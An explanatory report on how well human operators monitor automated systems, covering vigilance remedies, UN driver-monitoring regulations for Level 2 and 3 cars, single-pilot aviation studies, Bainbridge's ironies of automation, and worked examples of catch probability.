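Feedback is also difficult to give on a real watch because someone or something has to know the right answer. A car that could tell its driver about a missed fault could have warned the driver when the fault occurred. Employers can review recordings afterwards, but the driver learns of the mistake hours or days later.

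Supervision had a clearer effect in the Army experiments. During a 135-minute watch, a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant visited each of 20 trainees about four times and pointed out any signals the trainee missed during the visit. These trainees' detections fell too, but they did better than 20 trainees who had no visits. The supervisor's rank made no significant difference. Because the visits also interrupted the watch and provided feedback, the experiment does not show that authority alone kept people attentive.

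Being judged seems to improve monitoring. The National Academies describe a 1969 experiment by Klinger in which people monitored better beside someone else only if that person could see how well they were doing. Payment helped the Army trainees less. They did better than an unpaid group for only the first 20 minutes, and worse once the payments stopped.

Telling people how long the watch would last mainly changed at what point in the watch they did well. Trainees who knew the length and could see the time detected 18 per cent more signals in the last of five periods than in the fourth, but they did no better than the others over the whole watch. Extra effort near the end of a shift does little to help a monitor deal with a failure in the middle.

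### Stimulants

Caffeine and amphetamines can reverse the loss of attention that follows a lack of sleep, according to *Sleep Deprivation and Vigilant Attention*. These drugs and nicotine have also often made people faster and more accurate on vigilance tasks, apparently even when they were not already tired. Amphetamine and nicotine have also prevented performance from declining during a watch.

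The benefit of a stimulant ends when it wears off. Amphetamine and nicotine are addictive, which rules them out for routine work, and caffeine late in a shift can disrupt the sleep a monitor needs before the next one. Coffee is reasonable for an occasional bad night, but an employer who relies on it every night to keep monitors alert should change the shifts.

### Planting threats in luggage

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so they have good reason to expect that the next bag is harmless. Airports make threats more common by inserting artificial ones into X-ray images, a method called threat image projection. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to 1964, before airport screening, when Donald Broadbent was writing about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

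The formula for the best response criterion (c) shows why more signals should help. Suppose that one bag in 10,000 contains a threat, and that a screener has a d′ (ability to tell threats from harmless objects) of 2.68 and wants to make as few errors as possible. The best c is then 3.44, and the screener detects only about 2 per cent of threats. If projected images raise the share of bags with threats to 2 per cent, the best c falls to 1.45 and the screener detects 46 per cent. False alarms rise from almost none to about one harmless bag in 400. Real screeners consider a missed bomb much worse than an unnecessary search, so they would detect far more threats than these figures suggest, but frequent threats should still make them more willing to report one. Their d′ should not change.

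Researchers found such a shift in an experiment on searching luggage images. People searched several blocks of images with rare threats, then one with common threats, then another with rare threats. They performed better in that last block than in the first three and reported threats more readily. Their additional practice may explain part of the improvement. The experiment tested only a short burst of frequent threats, so it does not show how well the effect lasts over months of projection.

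Sensitivity is harder to check. In a study of 31 security officers, different instructions changed how readily the officers reported threats, and also changed their calculated sensitivity (d′ and A′). An airport could therefore mistake a change in its screeners' caution for a change in their skill.

Projected threats also make immediate feedback possible, because the software records where it inserts them and can show the screener whether each one was a hit or a miss. If an airport's hit rate rises after it introduces projection, the cause could be the feedback, the greater number of threats or both.

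Artificial signals probably have to resemble real ones to help. Bergum and Lehr gave three groups of trainees extra signals, either a separate light or a loud tone, that were easy to tell from the real signal, a failed lamp. These groups did no better than a group without extra signals, and tended to do slightly worse. The extra signals gave trainees something to respond to but no reason to expect more failed lamps.

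This method would be difficult to use with automated cars. A planted fault on a public road could kill someone, and a false obstacle in a remote operator's video could make the operator brake in front of real traffic. A company could plant faults safely in a simulator, but drivers who learn to expect faults more often there might not do so in their real car.

### Easier signals

Unlike these remedies, a change of display can make a faint signal clearer. Bergum and Lehr had 40 trainees watch the lamps, and they detected 82.2 per cent of signals. Another 40 watched a meter whose needle stayed near zero until a signal moved it by about 15 degrees. This group detected 94.9 per cent, missing less than a third as many signals as the lamp group, and its detection rate declined little over time.

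The National Academies chapter describes a similar benefit with sound. When Corcoran and colleagues made the sounds louder halfway through a watch, people detected more signals for the rest of it. People also do better when they can both see and hear a signal than when they can only see it or only hear it. These improvements last as long as the equipment does and require no extra effort from the monitor. But a designer can amplify only what the system measures, not an object that the car's sensors have missed.

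### Returning control for a while

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested whether people monitor automation better after doing its job themselves. The experiment used the same kind of flight simulation as the first complacency experiments, with automated engine gauges and three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group had to manage the gauges by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly had to do so. The automation then resumed the task.

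All the groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, the automation ran for roughly another 40 minutes, and both groups that had taken back the gauges detected significantly more failures than before. The manual period may have reminded people what a fault looked like, made them less willing to leave the gauges to the machine, or just given them a change. The experiment does not show how often a monitor would need such a period during months of work.

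Each planned return to manual driving means handing control to the driver and then back to the automation. Such handovers are easy with simulated gauges but riskier on a road, where drivers may need time to steady the car, so they should happen on a quiet stretch. Planned returns would also let drivers practice the skills they need in an emergency, which most other remedies do not.

A secondary task is meant to keep the person awake while the automation stays in control. In a 1959 experiment, people on watch missed fewer signals when they had an extra job, and trivia questions have helped keep drivers awake in a simulator. The benefit may end abruptly when the task does. The National Academies chapter describes an experiment by Gluckman in which people who went from two monitoring tasks to one did worse immediately afterwards than people who had only one throughout. A driver who stops a quiz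 to answer a takeover request makes a similar change just as they have to take control.

The task also has to be easy to stop, so a car maker that allows secondary tasks should put them on a mounted screen that goes blank when the car requests a takeover. For drivers who must watch the road themselves, the task could involve no more than listening and talking.

### Pedals, steering wheels and cameras

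Railways have long used devices that brake a train if its driver stops responding. Some require the driver to hold down a pedal, and others to press a button or pedal at intervals. These devices can stop a train whose driver has collapsed, but a driver can press a pedal out of habit without looking at the track. They can also miss a collapse. In 2003 a train derailed at Waterfall in New South Wales after its driver had a heart attack, and the official inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had probably kept the pedal down.

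Many cars with partial automation measure the turning force on the steering wheel to check that the driver is holding it. A driver who is watching the road carefully may still get a warning if their hand rests too lightly on the wheel, and a driver who is reading can avoid warnings by tugging at the wheel now and then. Cameras that track the head and eyes come closer to measuring attention. Systems that use them usually allow short glances away, then give a visual warning, a sound and finally a stronger intervention, such as slowing the car. If the first warning comes after five seconds, a car at 72 kilometres per hour has already travelled 100 metres, but a system that gave a warning for every glance at a mirror would soon annoy people into ignoring it.

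Attention warnings change how drivers behave. In 2024 IIHS reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and had never used a system like Autopilot. They drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received nearly 4,000 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. They quickly learned to respond to the first warning, so far fewer warnings escalated after the first week.

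The same drivers also learned how little the system required. As the weeks passed, they looked away and took their hands off the wheel more often around the time of a warning, and they returned to other activities sooner once it had stopped. The warnings interrupted long periods of inattention but did not keep the drivers watching. The study had no group without warnings, so it cannot show how much the warnings helped. It also tested only one car, which monitored drivers mainly through the steering wheel. Drivers would find it harder to satisfy a camera-based system by nudging the wheel.

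Even a perfectly accurate camera measures only where the driver is looking. Attention monitoring can help a driver notice an obstacle, but reminders did not prevent the test-track crashes in which drivers were already looking at the obstacle.

### Two people on watch

A second operator can catch signals that the first one misses. If each detects 70 per cent of signals and their misses are unrelated, between them they detect 91 per cent (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). They will also raise more false alarms. If each has a rate of 2 per cent, their combined rate is about 4 per cent.

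In one of the Army experiments, pairs of trainees shared a booth for 90 minutes and could talk about the signals. Their joint detection rate stayed high throughout, while the rate for people who watched alone fell in the second half-hour and did not recover. Other pairs could talk about anything except the signals, and the researchers scored each person separately. These people did not do significantly better than people who watched alone, and their detections declined too. Much of the jointly scored pairs' advantage therefore probably came from having two chances to detect each signal.

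The difference in scoring may explain some of the disagreement in this research. The National Academies chapter lists five studies in which teams detected more signals than lone monitors, work that found no advantage, and one study in which teams did worse. The chapter describes the evidence as too inconsistent for a strong endorsement of team monitoring.

The simple calculation for pairs also overestimates detection when partners have similar detection rates. Among trainees who shared a booth but worked independently, partners' detection rates correlated at 0.71 in one experiment and 0.77 in another. Suppose half of all pairs consist of two people who each detect 90 per cent of signals, and the other half consist of two people who each detect 50 per cent. The average person still detects 70 per cent, but the average pair detects 87 per cent instead of the calculated 91. The benefit of pairing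 would shrink further if partners got bored together or looked at the same distraction.

People may also check less because they think somebody else is checking. If this led each of two partners to detect only 45 per cent of signals, the pair would do no better than one person who detected 70 per cent. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that two-person crews in a flight simulation were about as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation had failed to report.

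Employers can reduce this problem by giving each person a separate duty and recording who noticed what. Klinger's result suggests that partners should be able to see each other's performance. Pairing requires a second salary for every watch, and the pair may still need breaks or supervision. In the last Army experiment, pairs with a supervisor and no breaks had the highest detection rate over 150 minutes, but the four combinations of pairing, breaks and supervision did not differ significantly.

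### Matching remedies to causes

Few of these experiments measured sensitivity, response criterion and lapses separately, so the table is partly inferred from how each remedy works. Readiness to act means being able to intervene and expecting to have to do so.

| Remedy | What it is most likely to improve | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks and rotation | Lapses | Extra staff and more handovers |
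| Feedback | Criterion and lapses | Someone must know the right answer |
| Supervision | Lapses | The supervisor's time |
| Stimulants | Lapses, especially after lost sleep | Side effects and worse sleep later |
| Projected threats | Criterion | More false alarms |
| Clearer or longer signals | Sensitivity | Cannot reveal what the system does not detect |
| Periodic manual control | Lapses and readiness to act | Two changes of control each time |
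| Permitted secondary tasks | Lapses caused by drowsiness | Slower takeovers |
| Pedals, wheel sensors and cameras | Long lapses | People can satisfy the sensor without attending |
| A second operator | The pair's detection rate, even if neither person improves | Twice the staff, and each may rely on the other |

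## What rules and standards ask of the human backup

Employers can choose among these remedies, but regulators require some of them in cars sold to the public. United Nations rules require a car with partial automation (Level 2) to check that its driver is watching, and a car with conditional automation (Level 3) to check that its driver could respond. The rules also specify when the car must begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping by itself, if nobody takes over.

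### The fallback-ready user

SAE International calls the person who backs up a Level 3 car the fallback-ready user. This person is on call and need not watch the road. According to FAME, they must be receptive to takeover requests and evident failures, properly qualified, and able to operate the vehicle. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation adds that they must hold a licence and always be available.

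A driver who is reading qualifies as a backup, because they would notice a loud alarm. The UN rules require a Level 3 car to shut down entertainment on its built-in displays as soon as it requests a takeover. The car can't do the same for a printed book, and drivers who are holding something take over later.

SAE's definition does not mention sleep. A sleeping driver who would wake to an alarm is arguably receptive to it, but the driver also has to be able to operate the vehicle, and sleep inertia makes that doubtful in the first minutes after waking.

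FAME specifies that an in-vehicle fallback-ready user sits in the driver's seat. Someone awake in the back seat can hear the alarm but cannot reach the pedals. The standard also allows for remote users, so a person outside the car could qualify if they had their own controls.

According to a 2021 interview about the standard in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, the person in the driver's seat is a driver, a fallback-ready user or a passenger, with "no in-betweens". These categories divide duties clearly, but people become drowsy gradually. Someone can be fit to respond at the start of a journey and unfit half an hour later without having decided to stop being the backup.

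### What a Level 3 car must do

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the conditions for approving cars that keep themselves in lane without supervision. UNECE's vehicle rules also apply in many countries outside Europe. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour. Since January 2023 it has allowed speeds up to 130 on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. Above 60, the car must be able to change lanes during a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

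| Time after the takeover request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Give a visual warning with sound or vibration |
| Within 4 s | Strengthen the warning and add vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| During the manoeuvre | Switch on the hazard lights and slow to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² |

The car keeps driving while it waits for a response. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

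For a limit known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough that it can stop before reaching the limit. A car that holds 130 kilometres per hour for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 520 metres. For something unexpected, such as a load falling from a lorry, the car must request a takeover as soon as it detects the problem, which may leave the driver less than ten seconds before the car reaches the load. But the car must itself be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, and to brake fully in an emergency. In many takeover experiments, by contrast, the driver had to avoid the obstacle.

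The car must also check that the driver is available. It requests a takeover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must have recorded at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a conscious head movement. Otherwise, it warns the driver, and it must request a takeover if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

If a driver falls asleep just after the car has recorded both signs, the car could take 30 seconds to give a warning, 15 more to request a takeover and at least another ten to begin stopping. At 130 kilometres per hour, it would travel about two kilometres in those 55 seconds. The delay is dangerous only if the car meets something it cannot handle during that time. A manufacturer may also choose a shorter interval.

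Drivers often touch the wheel before they understand the traffic. Regulation 157 partly allows for this, because taking hold of the wheel after a request switches off the automation only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Drivers can also take control by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. After the handover, the car may reduce its steering support gradually, which could help during the 35 to 40 seconds that drivers in the Leeds simulator needed to settle.

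### Ten seconds and the slowest drivers

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers who are awake. In the invented distribution of takeover times used earlier, about three drivers in 1,000 would take longer. But the slowest person in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took 25.7 seconds at 70 miles per hour. If a car at that speed began braking at 4 m/s² after ten seconds, it would stop about eight seconds before that driver took over.

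Regulation 157 therefore requires the car to stop itself if the driver responds too slowly. It must stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, which may be on the hard shoulder or in its own lane. A stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard to others, so a driver who fails to respond can still contribute to a crash. A driver who responds in nine seconds and then steers badly is also a risk, and the attention check offers only limited protection against that.

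In Regulation 157, UNECE accepts that a car may no longer meet the requirements after a severe failure, and asks it to aim for a safe transfer to the driver. A car that could always bring itself to a safe stop would need no human backup for safety and would come close to Level 4, but the regulation does not require this. The human backup may thus matter most in the rarest and most urgent failures, some of which, such as a brake failure, would also make the car hard to drive by hand.

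The regulation also requires the car to recognise every situation in which it needs the driver to take over, and the driver has no duty to watch for failures it does not signal.

### What a Level 2 car must do

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible and must constantly monitor the road. Its introduction warns of automation complacency, though it does not use that term.

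| | Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Regulation 157 (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's duty | Watch throughout | Be available to respond |
| What the car checks | Hands and direction of gaze | Seat, belt and signs of availability |
| Latest first warning | After 5 s of looking away | After 30 s without two signs of availability |
| When the car begins to stop | 10 s after the first strengthened warning, at the latest | 10 s after the takeover request, at the earliest |

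The ten-second limit in Regulation 157 protects the driver's time to respond, whereas the one in Regulation 171 limits how long an inattentive driver can continue. A Level 2 car must strengthen its warning within three seconds, so a driver who looks away and ignores every warning could travel for up to 18 seconds, or 650 metres at 130 kilometres per hour, before the car begins to stop.

Five seconds is also a long time to look away from the road. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, a critique by a European road-safety group, cites a 2006 study in which glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The study covered ordinary driving, so the risk may differ in a car that steers itself. Under Regulation 171, looking back at the road for as little as a fifth of a second can count as paying attention again. Manufacturers must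 have a way to deal with repeated short glances away, but they can choose the method. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the road.

Regulation 171 sets no minimum time budget. The car must warn of an approaching limit with "appropriate lead time", and its failures must remain controllable given the driver's reaction time. The manufacturer must list any limits that the car cannot detect, which only the driver can notice, and convince the approval authority that the car is still safe.

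### Changes in 2026

Regulators have been considering whether to let Level 2 drivers take their hands off the wheel more often. In January 2026, a UNECE working party adopted draft amendments to Regulation 171. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, Norway welcomed improvements to driver monitoring but warned that the hands-off provisions might bring these systems too close to automated driving. A further proposal from April would allow cars to withhold requests to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at speeds of up to 130 kilometres per hour (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The European Commission listed changes to Regulations 157 and 171 among the proposals up for adoption that June.

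Hands-off driving would make safety depend more on cameras, and drivers could no longer feel small steering errors through the wheel.

The UN's vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules require a manufacturer to present a safety case instead of prescribing fixed tests. The safety case must show, through a structured argument and evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

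*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary of the UN's automated-driving rules by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, distinguishes systems that need a human backup, or "fallback user", from those that do not. Where a system needs one, the car must verify that the person is ready before transferring control, and must bring itself to a lower-risk state if nobody responds. A manufacturer would presumably need evidence that its users can respond in the time they get, which would give takeover experiments a direct role in approval.

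According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to remove explanation for para. 7.3.1.14* (2026), experts recommended in April omitting a draft explanation of how the two kinds of system would differ when they fall back to a safe state, because their working group had not fully explored the question. The group plans at least two more rounds of amendments.

### A sleeping pilot as backup

European aviation regulators have considered letting the human backup sleep, which the Level 3 rules for cars do not allow. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would stay at the controls during the cruise and monitor the automation alone for long periods while the other rested. The resting pilot would have to wake and help if something went wrong.

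EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, commissioned a study of flights in which one pilot is at the controls while the other rests. The study concluded in June 2025 and could not sufficiently demonstrate that, with current cockpits, such flights would be as safe as those with two pilots at the controls. Its main concerns included fatigue and drowsiness in the pilot on duty, sleep inertia in the pilot who has to wake, and the loss of cross-checks between them. It also raised the difficulty of detecting when a lone pilot is incapacitated.

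This conclusion does not show that the flights would be unsafe. The researchers ran experiments to look for possible problems, and EASA cautioned that the number of participants was not statistically relevant, so the results cannot show how often a pilot would fail. In aviation, though, anyone proposing a change must show that it is safe enough, so a lack of evidence counts against the proposal.

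Existing long-haul flights cannot easily supply that evidence, because they carry extra crew so that two pilots remain at the controls while others sleep. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Aeromedical concerns about extended minimum crew operations*, argue that data from these flights cannot predict how monotony, in-flight sleep and sleep inertia would affect alertness with one pilot on duty. They also note that a lone pilot who unexpectedly needed the toilet would have to ask the resting pilot to take over. The backup might therefore have to wake even when nothing was wrong with the aircraft.

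### Why carmakers hesitate over Level 3

Some carmakers have retreated from Level 3, mostly for commercial reasons. According to a Reuters report that TimesLIVE carried in February 2026, Mercedes-Benz had halted its Level 3 programme in the United States, where it was the only company to have introduced such a system. Limits on speed, conditions and location had reduced demand, and the company planned an upgraded system within a few years. Stellantis had shelved its own project because of high costs, technological challenges and doubts about demand.

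Others were still going ahead. Ford planned to offer a system on affordable electric models from 2028, General Motors and Honda had announced plans, and China had approved its first Level 3 car in December 2025.

Cost is a large obstacle to Level 3 systems. Industry participants in a McKinsey survey estimated that developing one for motorways costs up to $1.5 billion, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. Carmakers may also be liable for more crashes once they tell drivers they can look away.

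Some executives and specialists told Reuters that passing control between the car and the driver is unworkable or unsafe. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, said the car has to detect that it needs help, warn the driver and keep driving until the driver takes over, which he said would take at least six seconds and probably much longer. He thought it made more sense to offer Level 4 in enough conditions to be useful.

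The two objections overlap, because a car that can drive safely while it waits for the driver to take over, and stop if nobody responds, is expensive to develop. But neither Mercedes-Benz nor Stellantis cited slow or inattentive drivers as its reason, so their decisions are weak evidence about how well people perform as backups.

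## Is a passive operator a weak backup?

The case against relying on a passive operator began in the process industries. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Designers automate a plant because they regard its operators as unreliable, but then leave those operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, including watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

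### Bainbridge's ironies

Taking over requires manual skills that monitoring does not exercise, and these skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may no longer have this skill. A process that needs a takeover probably has something wrong with it and calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

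Operators also need time to learn what a process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation must act on very little information.

She also doubted that people could monitor the automation. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm would therefore have to do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

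Bainbridge considered it a more serious irony that a company installs automation because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. If a computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. That judgement is a poor check if the company automated the decision because human judgement was inadequate.

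She did not conclude that companies should remove the operator. Some modes of operation cost too much to automate, and she expected the public to reject high-risk systems with no human component. She suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

### The argument in four premises

Together with the later experiments on vigilance and takeover, Bainbridge's ironies support this argument:

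1. Failures of reliable automation are rare.
2. People who watch for rare failures miss many of them.
3. People who notice a failure often need longer to correct it than the situation allows.
4. Known remedies do not close the gap.

Designers should therefore not count the operator as a dependable safety layer.

The conclusion is about what designers may assume, so it can be true even if operators prevent many accidents. Engineers in the process industries already put numbers on such assumptions. Guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) puts the typical chance that an operator fails to take the correct action in a well-designed system at one in ten. Companies may assume one in 100 at best, if they have taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keep them under review.

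### Failures that are not so rare

Failures may not be rare for pilots. Research by the Volpe Center, a US government transport laboratory, for the Federal Aviation Administration found that pilots regularly deal with systems that fail, malfunction or behave unexpectedly during normal flights. People who regularly handle such problems have a reason to stay alert, and they get practice. Bainbridge made a similar point about plants with frequent alarms.

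However, experience with one kind of failure may not help with another. A pilot who often sees faulty indicators still has little reason to suspect an autopilot with a perfect record. The relevant frequency is how often failures occur that only the person can catch. The argument doesn't apply where such failures are common, but few people would call that automation reliable. The early Autopilot owners, for example, met a tricky situation about every nine miles.

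### What professionals catch

Bainbridge's half-hour limit overstates the vigilance decrement. In the studies that Teichner collected, observers' detection rates fell by only about 10 percentage points on average, and the English mammogram readers showed no significant decline in cancer detection.

Professionals also catch real failures. A working group of industry experts and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, studied cockpit automation using accident and incident reports and observations of 9,155 flights. It noted that pilots' actions had prevented an accident in some major incidents. *Automation Vulnerabilities* (Rosenkrans, 2014) describes a US working group's finding that pilots of highly automated jets routinely handle difficult tasks, although the most demanding situations still make their work considerably more complex.

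Trained operators at the wheel of Waymo's cars averted an estimated 29 collisions or minor contacts over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. Whenever an operator switched the automation off, the company simulated what the car would have done otherwise. Five of the collisions it predicted this way were serious enough to set off an airbag.

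These records don't give a catch rate, because that also requires the number of failures that people missed. Waymo's cars had 17 actual contacts while an operator was on board, but in at least 13 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, which the operator could hardly have prevented. So the 17 can't all be counted as misses to give a catch rate of 29 out of 46, or 63 per cent. The records also leave out any mistake that the operator overlooked but that caused no contact.

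Someone who waits for a silent failure is more like the test-track drivers than the mammogram readers, who set their own pace. Twenty-eight per cent of those drivers crashed into an obstacle they were looking at. A safety layer that failed that often would be nearly three times as likely to fail as HSE's typical operator.

### Time to act and time to understand

Drivers take less than three seconds on average to intervene, and many experiments give them seven seconds. Operators in other settings may have minutes. Based on these figures, most people who notice a failure should have time to correct it.

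But averages don't show how slow the slowest people are, and more time may not help someone who misunderstands the problem. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, recounts the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, the autopilot stopped working and an alarm sounded. One pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled (its wings no longer produced enough lift). Lowering the nose would have ended the stall, but the crew never worked out what was happening, even though they had more than four minutes from the start of the problem.

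The pilots noticed the failure at once, so vigilance was not the problem, but lack of practice may have been. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, a US government audit, reports an estimate that automation is used for 90 per cent of flight time. It warns that pilots who usually fly with automation can make errors when something unexpected happens or when they switch to manual flying.

Lack of time is therefore a good reason to distrust a human backup when failures develop within seconds. When failures develop more slowly, whether to distrust the operator depends on how hard the failure is to understand. An operator with ten minutes, a clear alarm and a familiar procedure has a good chance of succeeding.

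### Whether remedies are enough

Some remedies, such as regular breaks and short periods of manual control, worked well in experiments. Researchers have mostly tested remedies one at a time, so a good combination might achieve more.

Nobody has shown that any combination of remedies keeps people catching very rare failures over months of work. Some remedies may also cause new problems. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies her idea to human-factors engineering, which relies on training, procedures, design and automation, using "irony" to mean a solution that makes a problem bigger. For example, a camera that checks whether a driver is watching the road is one more automated system that can fail without anyone noticing.

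The evidence thus supports a weaker premise: nobody has shown that the remedies close the gap. That premise is enough to support the conclusion, because a designer who relies on the operator needs evidence that the operator will succeed.

### Better automation and a worse monitor

The effect of a weak backup on safety depends on the catch probability. Combining understanding and acting into a single step gives:

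catch probability = P(notice) × P(correct in time, given noticed)

uncaught failures per hour = failures per hour × (1 − catch probability)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a machine fails once in 10,000 hours and its operator catches 90 per cent of the failures. Engineers then make the machine ten times more reliable. The operator now has less reason to watch and less practice at taking over, so the share of failures noticed falls to 62.5 per cent, and the share of those corrected in time falls to 80 per cent. The operator now catches only 50 per cent of failures.

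| Case | Machine failures | Catch probability | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 1 in 10,000 hours | 90% | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| Improved machine, actual result | 1 in 100,000 hours | 50% | 1 in 200,000 hours |
| Improved machine, if the designer assumes 90% | 1 in 100,000 hours | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 hours |

The improvement has made the system twice as safe, even though the operator has become much worse at catching failures. But a designer who still assumed that the operator catches 90 per cent of failures would claim one uncaught failure in a million hours, overstating the system's safety fivefold.

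A smaller improvement in reliability could make the system less safe. If the machine became only twice as reliable and the catch probability still fell to 50 per cent, an uncaught failure would occur once in 40,000 hours instead of once in 100,000. If the operator misses 50 per cent of failures instead of 10 per cent, the machine has to become more than five times as reliable before safety improves. A tenfold improvement cannot make this system less safe, because even if the operator caught nothing, an uncaught failure would occur only once in 100,000 hours. Nobody knows how far a real operator's catch probability would fall.

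### The value of half a backup

An operator who catches half of all failures halves the harm, if those failures are as serious as the ones they miss. Removing the operator from the improved machine would double the rate of uncaught failures, from one in 200,000 hours to one in 100,000. People can also handle failures that no designer foresaw, and Bainbridge thought they could be impressive problem solvers when they had enough time. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017), a paper on process safety, adds that operators can recognise a false alarm and so prevent a needless shutdown.

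This defence is strongest for slow failures. Bainbridge thought an operator could shut a process down by hand if it could safely be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she held that designers must provide a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If they cannot, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Between these extremes, operators may be able to gain time with a response they have practised until they can do it without having to think about it, but they need frequent sessions on a realistic simulator to keep it up.

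A single catch rate can hide how much better an operator is at catching slow failures than fast ones. Suppose half of a machine's failures take minutes to develop and the operator catches 90 per cent of those, while the other half take seconds and the operator catches 10 per cent. Overall, the operator catches 50 per cent and misses 50 per cent. Adding an automatic response that deals with 90 per cent of the fast failures would reduce the share missed to about 10 per cent. Training the operator to catch every slow failure would reduce it only to 45 per cent.

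### Interventions that do harm

People who can correct a machine can also interfere when it is right. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Elish describes how the operators mistakenly thought too much water was flowing and switched off pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. The control room did not show the cooling-water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that gave a misleading picture.

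According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, more than 99.9 per cent of the occasions when a person switched off the automation would not have led to any contact even if the person had not intervened. Very few of these interventions were related to safety, so most were not mistakes, but each required a person to take control of a moving car.

Suppose the operator of the improved machine also intervenes unnecessarily once every 100 hours. The operator prevents one accident in 200,000 hours by catching failures. If one unnecessary intervention in 2,000 causes an equally serious accident, the operator also causes one accident in 200,000 hours, cancelling the benefit. If the machine then becomes another ten times more reliable while the operator's habits stay the same, the operator will cause ten accidents for each one prevented.

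### An assumed response from pilots

A backup can also reduce safety by giving designers a reason to leave out other protection. Uber relied on its safety driver for emergency braking, and Boeing similarly relied on pilots when it developed the 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down while the pilots were flying by hand. Boeing assumed that if MCAS did this by mistake, the pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it immediately.

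NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing tested this in a simulator. Boeing moved part of the tail as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor reading that could trigger the software or the other alerts the same fault would set off. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on two consecutive flights of one Lion Air aircraft. The first crew eventually disconnected the system that was moving the tail and landed safely. The second crew countered more than 20 nose-down commands, the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed with 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same problem, and 157 people died.

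None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, whereas federal guidelines assumed four. According to CBS News, Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong. The crashes show the danger of basing a safety assessment on a human response that nobody has tested under realistic conditions, but they are not evidence of a vigilance decrement, because the crews were flying by hand amid several alerts.

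Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The term concerns blame, and it applies only if the person could not realistically have prevented the accident.

### When removing the person is safe

Removing an operator who prevents more harm than they cause lowers safety if nothing replaces them. Waymo estimated from its own simulations that its cars would have had 29 more contacts in 2019 without operators. A poor record of catching failures is therefore not enough reason to remove an operator.

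Safety does not fall if every failure develops too quickly for a person to correct, if the person's unnecessary interventions do as much harm as their catches prevent, or if an automatic backup catches at least as much as the person did. In the example with the improved machine, that backup would have to deal with half of all failures, including some that the machine does not detect.

### Counting only what someone has measured

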